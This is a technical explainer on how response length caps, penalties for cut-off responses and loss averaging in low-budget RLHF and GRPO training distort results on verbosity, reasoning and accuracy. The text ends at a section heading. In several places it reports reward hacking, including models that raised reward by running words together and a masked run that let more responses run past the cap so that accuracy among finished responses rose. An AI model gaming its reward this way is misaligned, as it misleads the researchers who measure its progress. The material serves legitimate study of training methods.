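# How response length caps in low-budget RLHF affect findings about verbosity, reward hacking and reasoning

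## What a response length cap is and why small-scale training uses one

A response length cap is the maximum number of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) that a language model may generate in one response. Reinforcement learning requires a cap because the model writes the training responses itself and might not stop on its own. People who train on one or a few GPUs tend to set the cap low because longer responses take more memory and time. Some responses are then cut off mid-sentence, and the training code has to handle them.

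Academic groups often work at this scale, and their experiments inform wider debates about whether reinforcement learning makes models long-winded, whether models learn to game their rewards, and how much their reasoning improves. It therefore matters whether and how the cap shaped those results.

### The training loop

In each training step, the model samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch. A reward function assigns each response a numerical reward, and an update adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The next step repeats this with the adjusted model. The model therefore learns only from text it generated within the cap.

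The model produces its response one token at a time and finishes by generating a special end token, which papers and software usually write as EOS. If the response reaches the cap before the end token appears, generation stops and the response is cut off (papers also call such a response truncated, clipped or overlong). The truncation rate is the share of responses that end this way. TRL, a widely used open-source training library from Hugging Face, logs it as the "clipped ratio". According to the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL also logs the average length of all responses and the average length of only those that reached an end token.

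The reward can come from two kinds of source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of responses which one people prefer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe the standard recipe while reproducing an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. The reward model assigns a score r to each response, and its training pushes the scores towards this relation:

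P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between two scores has a meaning here. A summary that scores 2 points above another should win about 88% of comparisons.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, so no reward model is needed. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward is hard to dispute, but the answer normally comes at the end of the response, which is the part that a cap removes.

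For the update, most of the work discussed here uses one of two methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. It makes a response more likely if the reward beat the prediction and less likely if it fell short, and it limits how far one update can move the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

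advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 responses to a maths problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 8 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Both methods often include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, although TRL's version of GRPO now leaves it out by default.

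Two things can go wrong with the reward. The first is verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality warrants. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found this bias in reward models for three tasks: answering general questions, answering technical questions and holding a conversation. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. They then used PPO to train a model with a reward based only on a target length. On general questions, this model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may also favour long answers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about quality than about the reward.

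Reward hacking is the broader problem of raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. Two of the smallest models that Huang and colleagues trained reached higher rewards by running words together without spaces, but a GPT judge preferred these models' summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

### Where the memory goes

Some of the memory used in training does not depend on response length. Huang and colleagues note that PPO-based RLHF typically holds three or four models on the GPU. A GRPO run with verifiable rewards can use far less memory because it needs no value model or reward model, and without the drift penalty it also needs no frozen copy of the starting model. The memory use that remains after these savings depends heavily on response length.

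Take Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that is popular for such experiments. In 16-bit precision its weights occupy about 3 GB. For every position in a text, the model outputs one score for each entry in its vocabulary, and the output layer has 151,936 entries. (That is slightly more than the 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens that the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) counts, so a few entries are spare.) A straightforward update computes these scores for all tokens of all responses, because it needs to know how probable each sampled token was. With 8 responses of 256 tokens and 32-bit scores, which take 4 bytes each:

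8 × 256 × 151,936 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.2 GB

With 8 responses of 4,096 tokens:

8 × 4,096 × 151,936 × 4 bytes ≈ 19.9 GB

The scores alone now take up more than six times as much space as the model. Computing the gradient can require a second array as large as the scores.

Generation has a memory cost of its own, the key-value cache. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the model stores two vectors per layer for each earlier token, a key and a value. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing with language models, gives the formula for their width: divide the model's hidden size by its number of attention heads, then multiply by the number of key-value heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a hidden size of 1,536, 12 attention heads, 2 key-value heads and 28 layers. Each vector therefore holds 1,536 / 12 × 2 = 256 numbers, and in 16-bit precision the cache for 8 responses of 4,096 tokens comes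 to:

8 × 4,096 × 28 layers × 2 vectors × 256 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.94 GB

The cache is about a twentieth of the size of the output scores, partly because groups of attention heads share keys and values. If each of the 12 attention heads had its own keys and values, the cache would be six times as large, about 5.6 GB. For this model, the update is more likely than the cache to exhaust memory, though people who have only run language models may expect the opposite.

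Both memory requirements grow in proportion to response length. At 32,768 tokens per response, the same 8 responses would need about 159 GB for output scores and 7.5 GB for the cache. Training code can avoid holding all the scores at once, but lowering the cap takes only one line of configuration.

A few long responses can raise the memory needed for a whole batch, because software commonly pads every sequence to the length of the longest. The TRL guide *reducing memory* warns that this can make memory use high even when most sequences are short. If seven responses end within 256 tokens and the eighth runs to 4,096, a padded batch still needs the full 19.9 GB. Whoever chooses the cap therefore has to allow enough memory for the longest response in the batch, even if most are much shorter.

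A cap also saves time. The model generates tokens one after another, so a batch isn't finished until its longest response is. Hugging Face says generation is often the main bottleneck in this kind of training. Singhal and colleagues, who ran each experiment on 2 GPUs, report that the cap strongly affected training speed. Even with most responses capped at 156 tokens, 200 steps of PPO took them about 16 hours.

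### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Papers and configuration files contain several numbers that look like a "maximum length", and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge the experiment.

The training cap limits response length while the model is learning, and the evaluation cap limits it when researchers test the finished model. The two can differ. Singhal and colleagues trained on general questions with a cap of 156 tokens and evaluated with a cap of 256. The trained model's test responses averaged 230 tokens, which is longer than any response it could have produced during training, so the reward model had never scored one of its responses at that length.

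The context window is the total number of tokens that a model or its generation software can handle, and the prompt and the response share it. Hugging Face advises users of vLLM, a fast generation engine that works with TRL, to set the window to at least the length of the longest prompt plus the response cap. A limit on the whole sequence can act as a response cap that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which trains models of 100 million parameters on synthetic problems, uses a maximum sequence length of 2,048 tokens. Under that limit, a 200-token problem leaves 1,848 tokens for the solution and an 800-token problem leaves 1,248, so if longer problems are also harder, the harder ones get less room. A model's generation length can also be shorter than its context window. For example, the smallest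 Qwen2.5 model has a context length of 32K tokens but a generation length of 8K.

The reward model's input limit exists only in RLHF. The reward model scores the prompt and response together, so if its software shortens long inputs, it scores something other than the full text. The range of lengths in the reward model's training data sets a softer limit. Huang and colleagues padded their reward model's training inputs to 638 tokens. During PPO, its inputs were at most 565 tokens (a prompt of up to 512 plus a response of up to 53), well within that range. If someone reused this reward model with a response cap of 1,024 tokens, it could have to score texts far longer than any in its training data, and a change in results might come from the reward model rather than the cap itself.

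### The caps people use

Caps in published work span almost three orders of magnitude. The summarisation task is at the short end, with a cap of 48 tokens in OpenAI's original version and 53 in the reproduction. Both numbers describe the same limit, because the longest reference summary has 48 tokens under one tokenizer and 53 under another, so token caps are not quite comparable across model families.

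The longest caps appear in recipes for reasoning models. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published work in TRL, lists caps of 32,768 tokens for the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 model and 20,480 for DAPO, an open recipe for large-scale reasoning training. It lists 3,000 for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how the update accounts for length. In *PAEC*, a recent small-scale example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar cap of 3,072 tokens to train a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, and gave limited computing power as the reason for the model's size.

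| Work or software | Task | Training cap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 53 |
| Singhal and colleagues | General questions; conversation | 156 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Technical questions | 256 |
| TRL's default for GRPO | Any | 256 |
| Dr. GRPO | Mathematics | 3,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | 3,072 |
| DAPO | Mathematics | 20,480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 32,768 |

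Many users will never change the default cap. In TRL's current documentation, the setting is called max_completion_length and defaults to 256 tokens, with 8 responses per prompt. The April 2025 edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gave the same value, along with a separate 512-token limit on prompts that is no longer listed. The training library Oumi also defaults to 256 tokens. TRL's introductory example trains a small Qwen model on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, and it doesn't set a cap. Someone who copies it is running a reasoning experiment with a cap of 256 tokens per response, 1/128 of DeepSeek's, perhaps without noticing.

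Whether a cap of 256 tokens is too low depends on the task. In the data that Singhal and colleagues used, the average conversational response had 45 tokens, so a cap of 156 left plenty of room. The average technical response had 236 tokens, barely under the cap of 256, and their model already wrote about 203 tokens per technical answer before reinforcement learning began. The effect of a cap depends on how often responses reach it, and a cap that looks high can still be restrictive if training makes the model write more. A run is effectively uncapped when almost no responses reach the limit.

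A tight cap can change what the model learns, what the researchers measure, or both. It affects learning because training never rewards text past the limit and may penalize the model for reaching it. It affects measurement when researchers compute lengths, scores or error rates from responses that the cap cut off. A model that appears to have become concise may have learned to write short answers, or it may still be generating long answers that get cut off at the cap.

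## How a cut-off response is scored and enters the loss

Training code has four common ways to reward a response that the cap cuts off. It can score the fragment as if it were complete, give it zero, give it a fixed penalty, or subtract a penalty that grows as the length nears the cap. Some recipes instead mask cut-off responses, which means leaving them out of the update. The update minimises the loss, which makes each token in a response more or less likely depending on the reward. The way the loss averages over tokens can lengthen or shorten responses even when the reward does not depend on length.

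In GRPO, adding the same number to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. *DAPO* (2025) describes a large-scale recipe that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, but rewards of 1 and 0 would produce identical advantages. The effect of giving a cut-off response 0 therefore depends on the other rewards in its group. It penalises the response if wrong answers also get 0 and some responses are correct, but would favour it over wrong answers if those got −1.

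### Scoring the fragment as if it were complete

In RLHF, the simplest code passes whatever text exists to the reward model. With a cap of L tokens, a cut-off response gets:

reward = reward model's score for (prompt, first L tokens)

This rule does not depend on whether the response ended. Suppose the cap is 156 tokens and verbosity bias adds 0.01 to the score for every token. A complete answer of 100 tokens gains 1.00 from its length, while a response that would have run to 400 tokens is cut off at 156 and gains 1.56. Because each token up to the cap raises the score and ending the response adds nothing, the truncation rate should climb during training.

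The reward models that Huang and colleagues trained did not treat a fragment like a finished text. Their training used only the score at the end token, which left the scores at other tokens undefined. In practice those scores were almost always negative, in every reward model and for every kind of response the researchers examined. For one summary, a reward model gave 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. If the cap had removed just the last two tokens, the score would have dropped by about 2.5 points.

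So a rule that appears not to penalize length can contain a large accidental penalty, depending on how the code scores cut-off responses. If the software reads the score at the last token, whatever that token is, a cut-off response gets a more or less arbitrary score, which in this case would usually be low. If the software first appends an end token, the reward model scores the fragment as a text that has ended, and any verbosity bias can operate freely up to the cap. When a paper mentions only a reward model and a cap, readers can't tell whether training encouraged or discouraged responses long enough to be cut off.

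### Zero when there is no answer

In RLVR, a cut-off response usually has no final answer to check, so it gets the same 0 as a wrong one. This encourages the model to finish within the cap, but it also penalizes sound reasoning that exceeds it. In the earlier group, where 2 of 8 responses were correct, a response cut off just before the right answer would still get an advantage of −0.58, and the update would make its reasoning less likely. *DAPO* describes this as reward noise, because the reward may not distinguish bad reasoning from reasoning that was merely too long.

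If the cap is low enough, the reward gives no learning signal at all, rather than a noisy one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The first version used a cap of 256 tokens, which is TRL's default. Every response was cut off and failed the check, so every advantage was zero. The final version used a cap of 1,024 tokens. About 3% of its responses were cut off, and its reward, which combines correctness and format, reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.0.

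Verma has no truncation rate or reward for the version in between, so we can't tell how high the cap needed to be. But the results at the two endpoints differ starkly, and the model could learn the task almost perfectly. When the reward stayed flat, Verma first suspected the reward function, the advantages, the learning rate and the algorithm. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't work on Countdown.

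A less extreme cap prevents the model from learning from only some of the prompts. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten the responses of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They deliberately chose the simplest possible length penalty, giving zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. The limit was severe, since the model's responses before training averaged 3,999 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 13,241 on AIME-24, a set of harder competition problems. Early in training, all 16 responses got zero reward on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because all 16 were too long. The model could learn nothing from those prompts, which would tend to be the ones that need the longest solutions.

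When only a few responses in a group finish, GRPO strongly reinforces the ones that happened to be short enough. If 1 response out of 16 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so that response gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured the variance of the advantages before training and found 0.29 at a limit of 16,000 tokens, 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000, so most of the rise came with the tightest limit. With standard GRPO, accuracy on AIME-24 kept falling as responses got shorter. When they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

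Without a further fix, the model also shortened its responses more than it needed to. They settled near 2,000 tokens, although it could have used 4,000 without any penalty. By the middle of training, the share of prompts for which all 16 responses were correct was approaching 40%, and Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the plateau to overfitting to these easy prompts. This explanation seems incomplete, because a group with equal rewards contributes essentially nothing to the update. The model more likely learned to write short responses from the groups with mixed rewards, where the responses that finished in time were also the shorter ones.

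The fix was dynamic sampling, a method from *DAPO*. The code discards every prompt whose responses all have the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. With this change, response length fell quickly at first and then grew again to use the available 4,000 tokens. The complete recipe, which also loosens a limit on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, cut the average length across five benchmarks from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. In tests that allowed 32,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME-24 was 55.4% before training and 55.6% after. Giving cut-off responses zero reward therefore lowered accuracy in one run but not in another, depending on how the code normalised the rewards and which prompts it kept. The successful recipe needs extra sampling, which may take too much compute for someone with a single GPU.

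A cut-off response may also get a score other than zero, depending on the program that extracts the answer. A lenient program may take the last number in the text if it finds no marked answer. In one evaluation that Verma describes, the model's reasoning filled the 512-token limit before it reached the answer, and the program extracted an intermediate number instead, which made the model look broken. The model scored 90.5% with a 2,048-token limit, reasoning mode switched off and a stricter program. A training reward with the same leniency would score cut-off responses by their last number, which adds noise and can reinforce early guesses.

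### A fixed penalty for a response that does not end

RLHF code can avoid scoring fragments altogether. The version in the Reddit summarisation work is known as the EOS trick:

reward = reward model's score if the response contains an end token, −1 otherwise

Huang and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from OpenAI's code and earlier papers. The model always samples tokens up to the cap, even after it produces an end token. The code then discards everything after the first end token and scores the remaining text with the reward model. If there is no end token, it replaces the score with −1. Huang and colleagues only suspect that OpenAI's original project replaced scores this way, but it would explain why the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended before the limit.

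The trick gives cut-off summaries a defined score, and it is supposed to encourage concise summaries. How strongly it does so depends on what finished summaries score. The code shifts the reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. Scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9, depending on the size of the reward model, so the −1 given to a cut-off summary is a mild penalty, only about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation below an average reference. In an example that Huang and colleagues print, the human-written summary scored −1.66 and the summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.42. Both were complete, yet both scored lower than a summary that never ended would have under this rule.

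One example can't establish how often this happens. The incentive to finish should also grow during training, because finished responses score higher as the model improves. After PPO, the summary for the same post scored 2.87, so receiving −1 instead would mean a loss of almost 4 points. The penalty is therefore weakest at the start of training, when the model may need it most. With a reward model that scores on a different scale, −1 could be too harsh or have little effect, so anyone who reuses it needs to compare it with the scores of finished responses.

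A penalty can only teach the model to end its responses if the model sometimes does so. Huang and colleagues warn that in the supervised training before reinforcement learning, many people also use the end token as the padding token, so the code ignores it along with the padding. Models trained this way often keep writing without stopping. In a capped run, this would cause a high truncation rate unrelated to the reward.

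Fixed penalties also appear in RLVR. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They wanted the model to admit when it didn't know. A correct answer scored +1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ, with λ varied from 0 to 20. Breaking the required format subtracted another 0.5λ, and reaching the 4,096-token limit counted as breaking it. Their worked example for λ = 20 implies that a cut-off response scored −1.5λ in total, compared with −λ for a complete but wrong answer.

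Before training, the cap cut off 90% of the responses to hard puzzles and 25% of those to easy ones. These rates alone would go a long way towards teaching the model when to abstain. With λ = 1, attempting a puzzle has an expected reward of:

P(correct) − P(wrong) − 1.5 × P(cut off)

Even if every response that finished were correct, the average score for trying a hard puzzle would be 0.10 − 1.5 × 0.90 = −1.25, which is worse than the 0 for "I don't know". For an easy puzzle, the same assumption gives 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.25 ≈ +0.38, so trying scores better than abstaining. After training with a penalty, the models abstained on 60–95% of hard puzzles and, at moderate penalties, on only 5–10% of easy ones.

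Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning which problems it can reliably solve. That may be partly right, but at the start of training, "hard" and "too long for the cap" were almost the same thing. The prompt also instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Still, with λ = 0, where neither errors nor cut-off responses were penalized, the model learned to answer about 84% of all puzzles correctly under the same cap, though with slightly different training settings. The penalties may have led the other models to give up on hard puzzles before they had learned to solve them briefly. Because all the runs had the same cap, the experiment can't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of tokens.

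### A penalty that grows near the cap

A fixed penalty has a cliff. A correct response that ends one token before the cap gets full marks, and one that needs another token gets the worst possible reward. *DAPO* replaces the cliff with a slope, which it calls soft overlong punishment. The code adds a length term to the reward for correctness:

- 0, if length ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − length) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < length ≤ L_max
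- −1, if length > L_max

Here L_max is the cap and L_cache is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. *DAPO* allows 16,384 tokens without a penalty and adds a zone of 4,096 tokens, for a cap of 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A wrong response of the same length gets −1.5, and a cut-off response without an answer gets −2. A correct response that only just fits gets 0 and a short wrong one gets −1, so with these settings any correct response within the cap scores higher than any wrong one.

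GRPO's normalisation can upset this balance. Suppose all 8 responses to a prompt are correct, but one runs halfway into the penalty zone, so it gets a reward of 0.5 and the others get 1. After normalisation, the long response has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. The advantages would be the same if the long response were wrong and the other seven were right. A penalty of 0.01 would also have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. DAPO avoids the problem because its dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer is correct. A small-scale recipe that uses the penalty without dynamic sampling will make some updates based only on length.

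In *DAPO*, adding the soft penalty raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 38 to 41. The recipe already included masking and a change to the limits on each update. *DAPO* adds its changes cumulatively, so the 3-point gain might have been larger or smaller in another order. The full recipe raised the score from 30 to 50.

*VL Norm* (2025) reports less encouraging results from testing the full DAPO recipe on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model and a penalty zone of 2,048 tokens. The soft penalty produced the shortest responses of all the variants, and the paper concludes that this limited both exploration and performance. Masking produced the longest responses and didn't help either.

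Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, give the clearest example of a length penalty that did more harm than good. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents, and the reward was the share of listed criteria that the answer met. Training made the model's reasoning longer, and the trained model invented facts slightly more often, so they suspected reward hacking. They added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero at 16,000.

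| Training | Score on CL-bench | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.80 | 7,626 |
| Standard reward | 24.60 | 10,481 |
| With length penalty | 20.91 | 4,012 |
| Half the reward for meeting all criteria | 22.80 | 14,398 |

The penalty removed the whole gain and left the model below its starting point. The model's median reasoning length also fell to half the length at which the penalty began, much as the DLER model had settled at half its limit. A median gives little information about the longest responses, though, and if a model's response lengths vary widely, its median may have to be well below a threshold for most responses to stay under it. In the table's last row, a different change to the reward produced the longest reasoning of all but no improvement over the starting model, so the table is not a simple case for longer reasoning.

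The same penalty can be much stricter in one paper than in another. *ReSPO* (2026), which reports training a 30-billion-parameter model, uses DAPO's penalty with a cap of only 8,192 tokens but keeps the original 4,096-token penalty zone. The penalty therefore covers the upper half of the permitted range, compared with a fifth in the original. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, lower the maximum penalty to 0.3 and start it much closer to the cap.

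| Work | Penalty starts at (tokens) | Full penalty at (tokens) | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 16,384 | 20,480 | 1 |
| *ReSPO* | 4,096 | 8,192 | 1 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, text models | 28,672 | 32,768 | 0.3 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, vision-language model | 3,584 | 4,096 | 0.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 8,000 | 16,000 | The whole reward |

The penalty also changes what the training log records. *ReSPO* plots "penalized training accuracy", which equals ordinary accuracy when no response enters the zone and can drop below zero when wrong responses do. A rise in this curve could mean that the model solves more problems, or that it solves the same number in fewer tokens.

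The exact shape of the penalty may not matter much. Liu, Dong and colleagues combined their recipe with several length penalties from earlier work. With the more elaborate penalties, models reached the same accuracy at a given length as they did when cut-off responses simply received zero reward. Simply cutting responses off also took the least compute in training, because the other methods had to let long responses continue.

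### How the loss itself favours some lengths

So far the length effects have come from the reward. But two runs with identical rewards can still drift towards different lengths, because the code has to spread each response's advantage over its tokens. Standard GRPO first averages over the tokens of each response and then over the group. Each token therefore carries this weight:

weight per token = advantage of the response / (group size × length of the response)

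Suppose two wrong responses from the earlier group each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 256 tokens and the other was cut off at a cap of 4,096. If we leave out the group size, which is the same for both, each token of the short response gets −0.58 / 256 ≈ −0.0023. Each token of the long one gets −0.58 / 4,096 ≈ −0.00014, a sixteenth as much. Longer wrong responses are therefore penalized less per token. Among correct responses, the tokens of shorter ones are reinforced more strongly.

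Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by response length and by the group's standard deviation. In their experiments, wrong responses grew steadily longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote longer and longer responses during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the loss. They also checked several popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by response length, even though PPO's formula doesn't.

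Dividing the loss by response length weakens the incentive to finish within the cap. A cut-off response has the maximum length, so if it gets the same zero reward as other failures, its tokens receive the smallest penalty in the group. Because a cut-off response contains no end token, the update can raise the probability of ending only indirectly, by lowering the probability of the tokens that the model generated instead. Dividing by 4,096 makes each of these reductions very small.

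*RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some evidence that incorrect responses drive the growth in length. It compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method, and the one trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than the one trained only on correct responses.

Liu, Yin and colleagues agree about the arithmetic but think the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. They consider it much more harmful in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant that excludes whole responses, rather than individual tokens, from the update when the model has already moved too far. With their settings, this check removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and among these the bias favours shorter ones.

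Their experiments fit this account. When they trained the same vision-language model with each method, keeping everything else constant, its responses grew longer with GRPO and collapsed to short ones with GSPO. They then multiplied each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. With this correction, a 7-billion-parameter text model averaged 3,940 tokens per response on validation problems, compared with 2,611 without it. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014 tokens with the correction and 6,757 without it. The rewards were the same in each comparison, and their only length term was the small penalty near the cap, so the loss must have caused the difference.

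The two accounts can both be right. Dividing by length encourages short correct responses and long wrong ones, and the balance between them depends on how many responses are correct and which ones the algorithm discards. Early in training on hard problems, most responses are wrong, so length should tend to grow. The training data also matter. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder maths problems to the training set, the GSPO model's responses grew longer instead of collapsing. An increase in length during a low-budget run is therefore weak evidence of either a verbosity bias in the reward or better reasoning, unless the experimenter knows how the code averages the loss.

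*DAPO* instead averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so every token counts equally and a long response has more influence than a short one. According to the paper, averaging within each response had failed to suppress gibberish and repetition in very long responses, and the change made the growth in length healthier, but it added only 1 point on AIME 2024. *VL Norm* compared three methods on Countdown and maths problems with two sizes of model. The average score was 0.680 for GRPO's division by length, 0.672 for DAPO's method and 0.662 for Dr. GRPO's. The method that Liu, Chen and colleagues designed to remove the length bias therefore did not improve accuracy in this comparison, scoring about 2 points below GRPO's.

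It is also possible to divide every response by the same constant, and the cap is a convenient constant. All tokens with the same advantage then get the same weight, which removes the preference for long wrong answers. But the cap now sets the size of the update:

weight per token = advantage of the response / (group size × cap)

If the cap rises from 256 to 4,096 tokens and the model's responses stay at 200 tokens, each token's weight in the loss shrinks to a sixteenth of what it was. With plain gradient descent, this would be the same as dividing the learning rate by 16. Most of the recipes discussed here use a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so much of the difference cancels out. Some of it remains if the code also limits the overall size of the gradient, as Mohamadi and colleagues did. Gradients that exceed the limit at a cap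 of 256 may fall below it at 4,096, and batches with unusually large gradients then have more influence on the model. An experimenter comparing the two caps would therefore be changing the optimisation as well as the maximum response length.

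## What happens when cut-off responses are left out of training

Every reward for a cut-off response involves a guess about how the response would have ended. Masking avoids the guess, so it doesn't penalize sound reasoning that merely ran too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, writes DAPO's version of the mask like this:

m_i = 1 if response i contains an end token, 0 otherwise

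loss = −(sum of m_i × the token terms of response i) / (sum of m_i × length of response i)

The mask also removes a cut-off response's tokens from the denominator, which matters when the loss averages over tokens. If five responses end after 2,000 tokens each and three run into a cap of 8,192, those three contain 24,576 of the 34,576 tokens, or 71%. Without a mask, most of the update goes into making unfinished text less likely. With the mask, each token of the finished responses counts about 3.5 times as much.

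Masking can also remove undeserved rewards. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes weaker models that reach the right answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the limit. Without masking, a program that finds the answer in the text gives the response full marks, and the update reinforces the failure to stop.

Experimenters usually have to turn masking on themselves. In Unsloth, a library popular for training on a single GPU, the setting is called mask_truncated_completions and is off by default, according to Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*.

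### One group under three treatments

Consider a GRPO group of eight responses, of which 3 are correct, 2 are wrong and 3 are cut off. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The code can apply the mask before or after it computes the group's average, and the advantages differ:

| Responses | Reward | No mask | Mask before averaging | Mask after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
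| 3 correct | 1 | +1.29 | +0.82 | +1.29 |
| 2 wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −1.22 | −0.77 |
| 3 cut off | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the eight rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. If the code removes the three cut-off responses before calculating these statistics, the remaining five rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. If it applies the mask after calculating the advantages, the finished responses keep the advantages they had without a mask, and the code sets those of the cut-off responses to zero.

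Under either mask, a response that runs past the cap does better than one that finishes with a wrong answer, whereas without a mask the two do equally badly. Masked responses contribute nothing to the update, so it can't directly reinforce running past the cap. But when the update makes wrong answers less likely, some of their probability can shift to responses that don't finish.

The two masks differ in how strongly they encourage finishing. With the mask before averaging, the advantages of the five finished responses add up to zero, so the update does not encourage finishing overall. With the mask after averaging, they add up to about +2.3, because the cut-off responses still lower the group's average. If an experimenter reports only that "truncated responses were masked", readers can't tell which of the two algorithms was used.

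In work on agents, a limit on the number of turns can also cut off a response. Two papers in this area apply the mask after averaging. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to search long videos for clues, computes ordinary group advantages and then sets the advantage to zero for any response that exceeds the token or turn limit. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does the same for research agents, keeping cut-off responses in the average so that they still affect the advantages of the others.

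### Better answers from fewer finished responses

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared all three treatments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths and code with a cap of 8K tokens and groups of 16 responses. In their main run, which used the same starting model and cap, about 40% of responses were cut off at first.

| | No mask | Mask after averaging | Mask before averaging |
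|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate | Fell | Between the other two | Rose steadily |
| Accuracy over all training responses | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Accuracy among finished responses | Dropped sharply at first | Dropped sharply at first | Rose |
| AIME 2024 accuracy with a 32K limit | Same | Same | Same |

Overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do, so it can fall even as accuracy among finished responses rises. This explains the apparent contradiction in the results for the mask before averaging. In the eight-response group, 60% of the finished responses and 37.5% of all responses are correct. If the model later produces 2 correct, 1 wrong and 5 cut-off responses, accuracy among the finished ones rises to 67% while overall accuracy falls to 25%.

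He and colleagues write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". The description fits, although the average reward from the answer checker fell across all responses. The mask had in effect made accuracy among finished responses the training objective, and that accuracy rose. An experimenter who plotted only that accuracy would see steady progress.

The equal scores at 32K suggest that masking did no lasting damage, since the model that kept running past 8K solved as many problems as the others when allowed longer responses. But the equal scores also weaken the main argument for masking, which is that penalties for unfinished reasoning teach a model to avoid sound methods. If that had happened, the unmasked run should have scored lower at 32K. It matched the others with shorter responses, so He and colleagues left the mask out of their final recipe.

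The test could have missed a small difference. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and each score averages 32 attempts per problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for such a score, so a 2-point gap between two runs could easily be chance. He et al. also suggest that the mask before averaging may not have helped because the rising truncation rate left fewer responses to learn from.

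### The same problem with a value model

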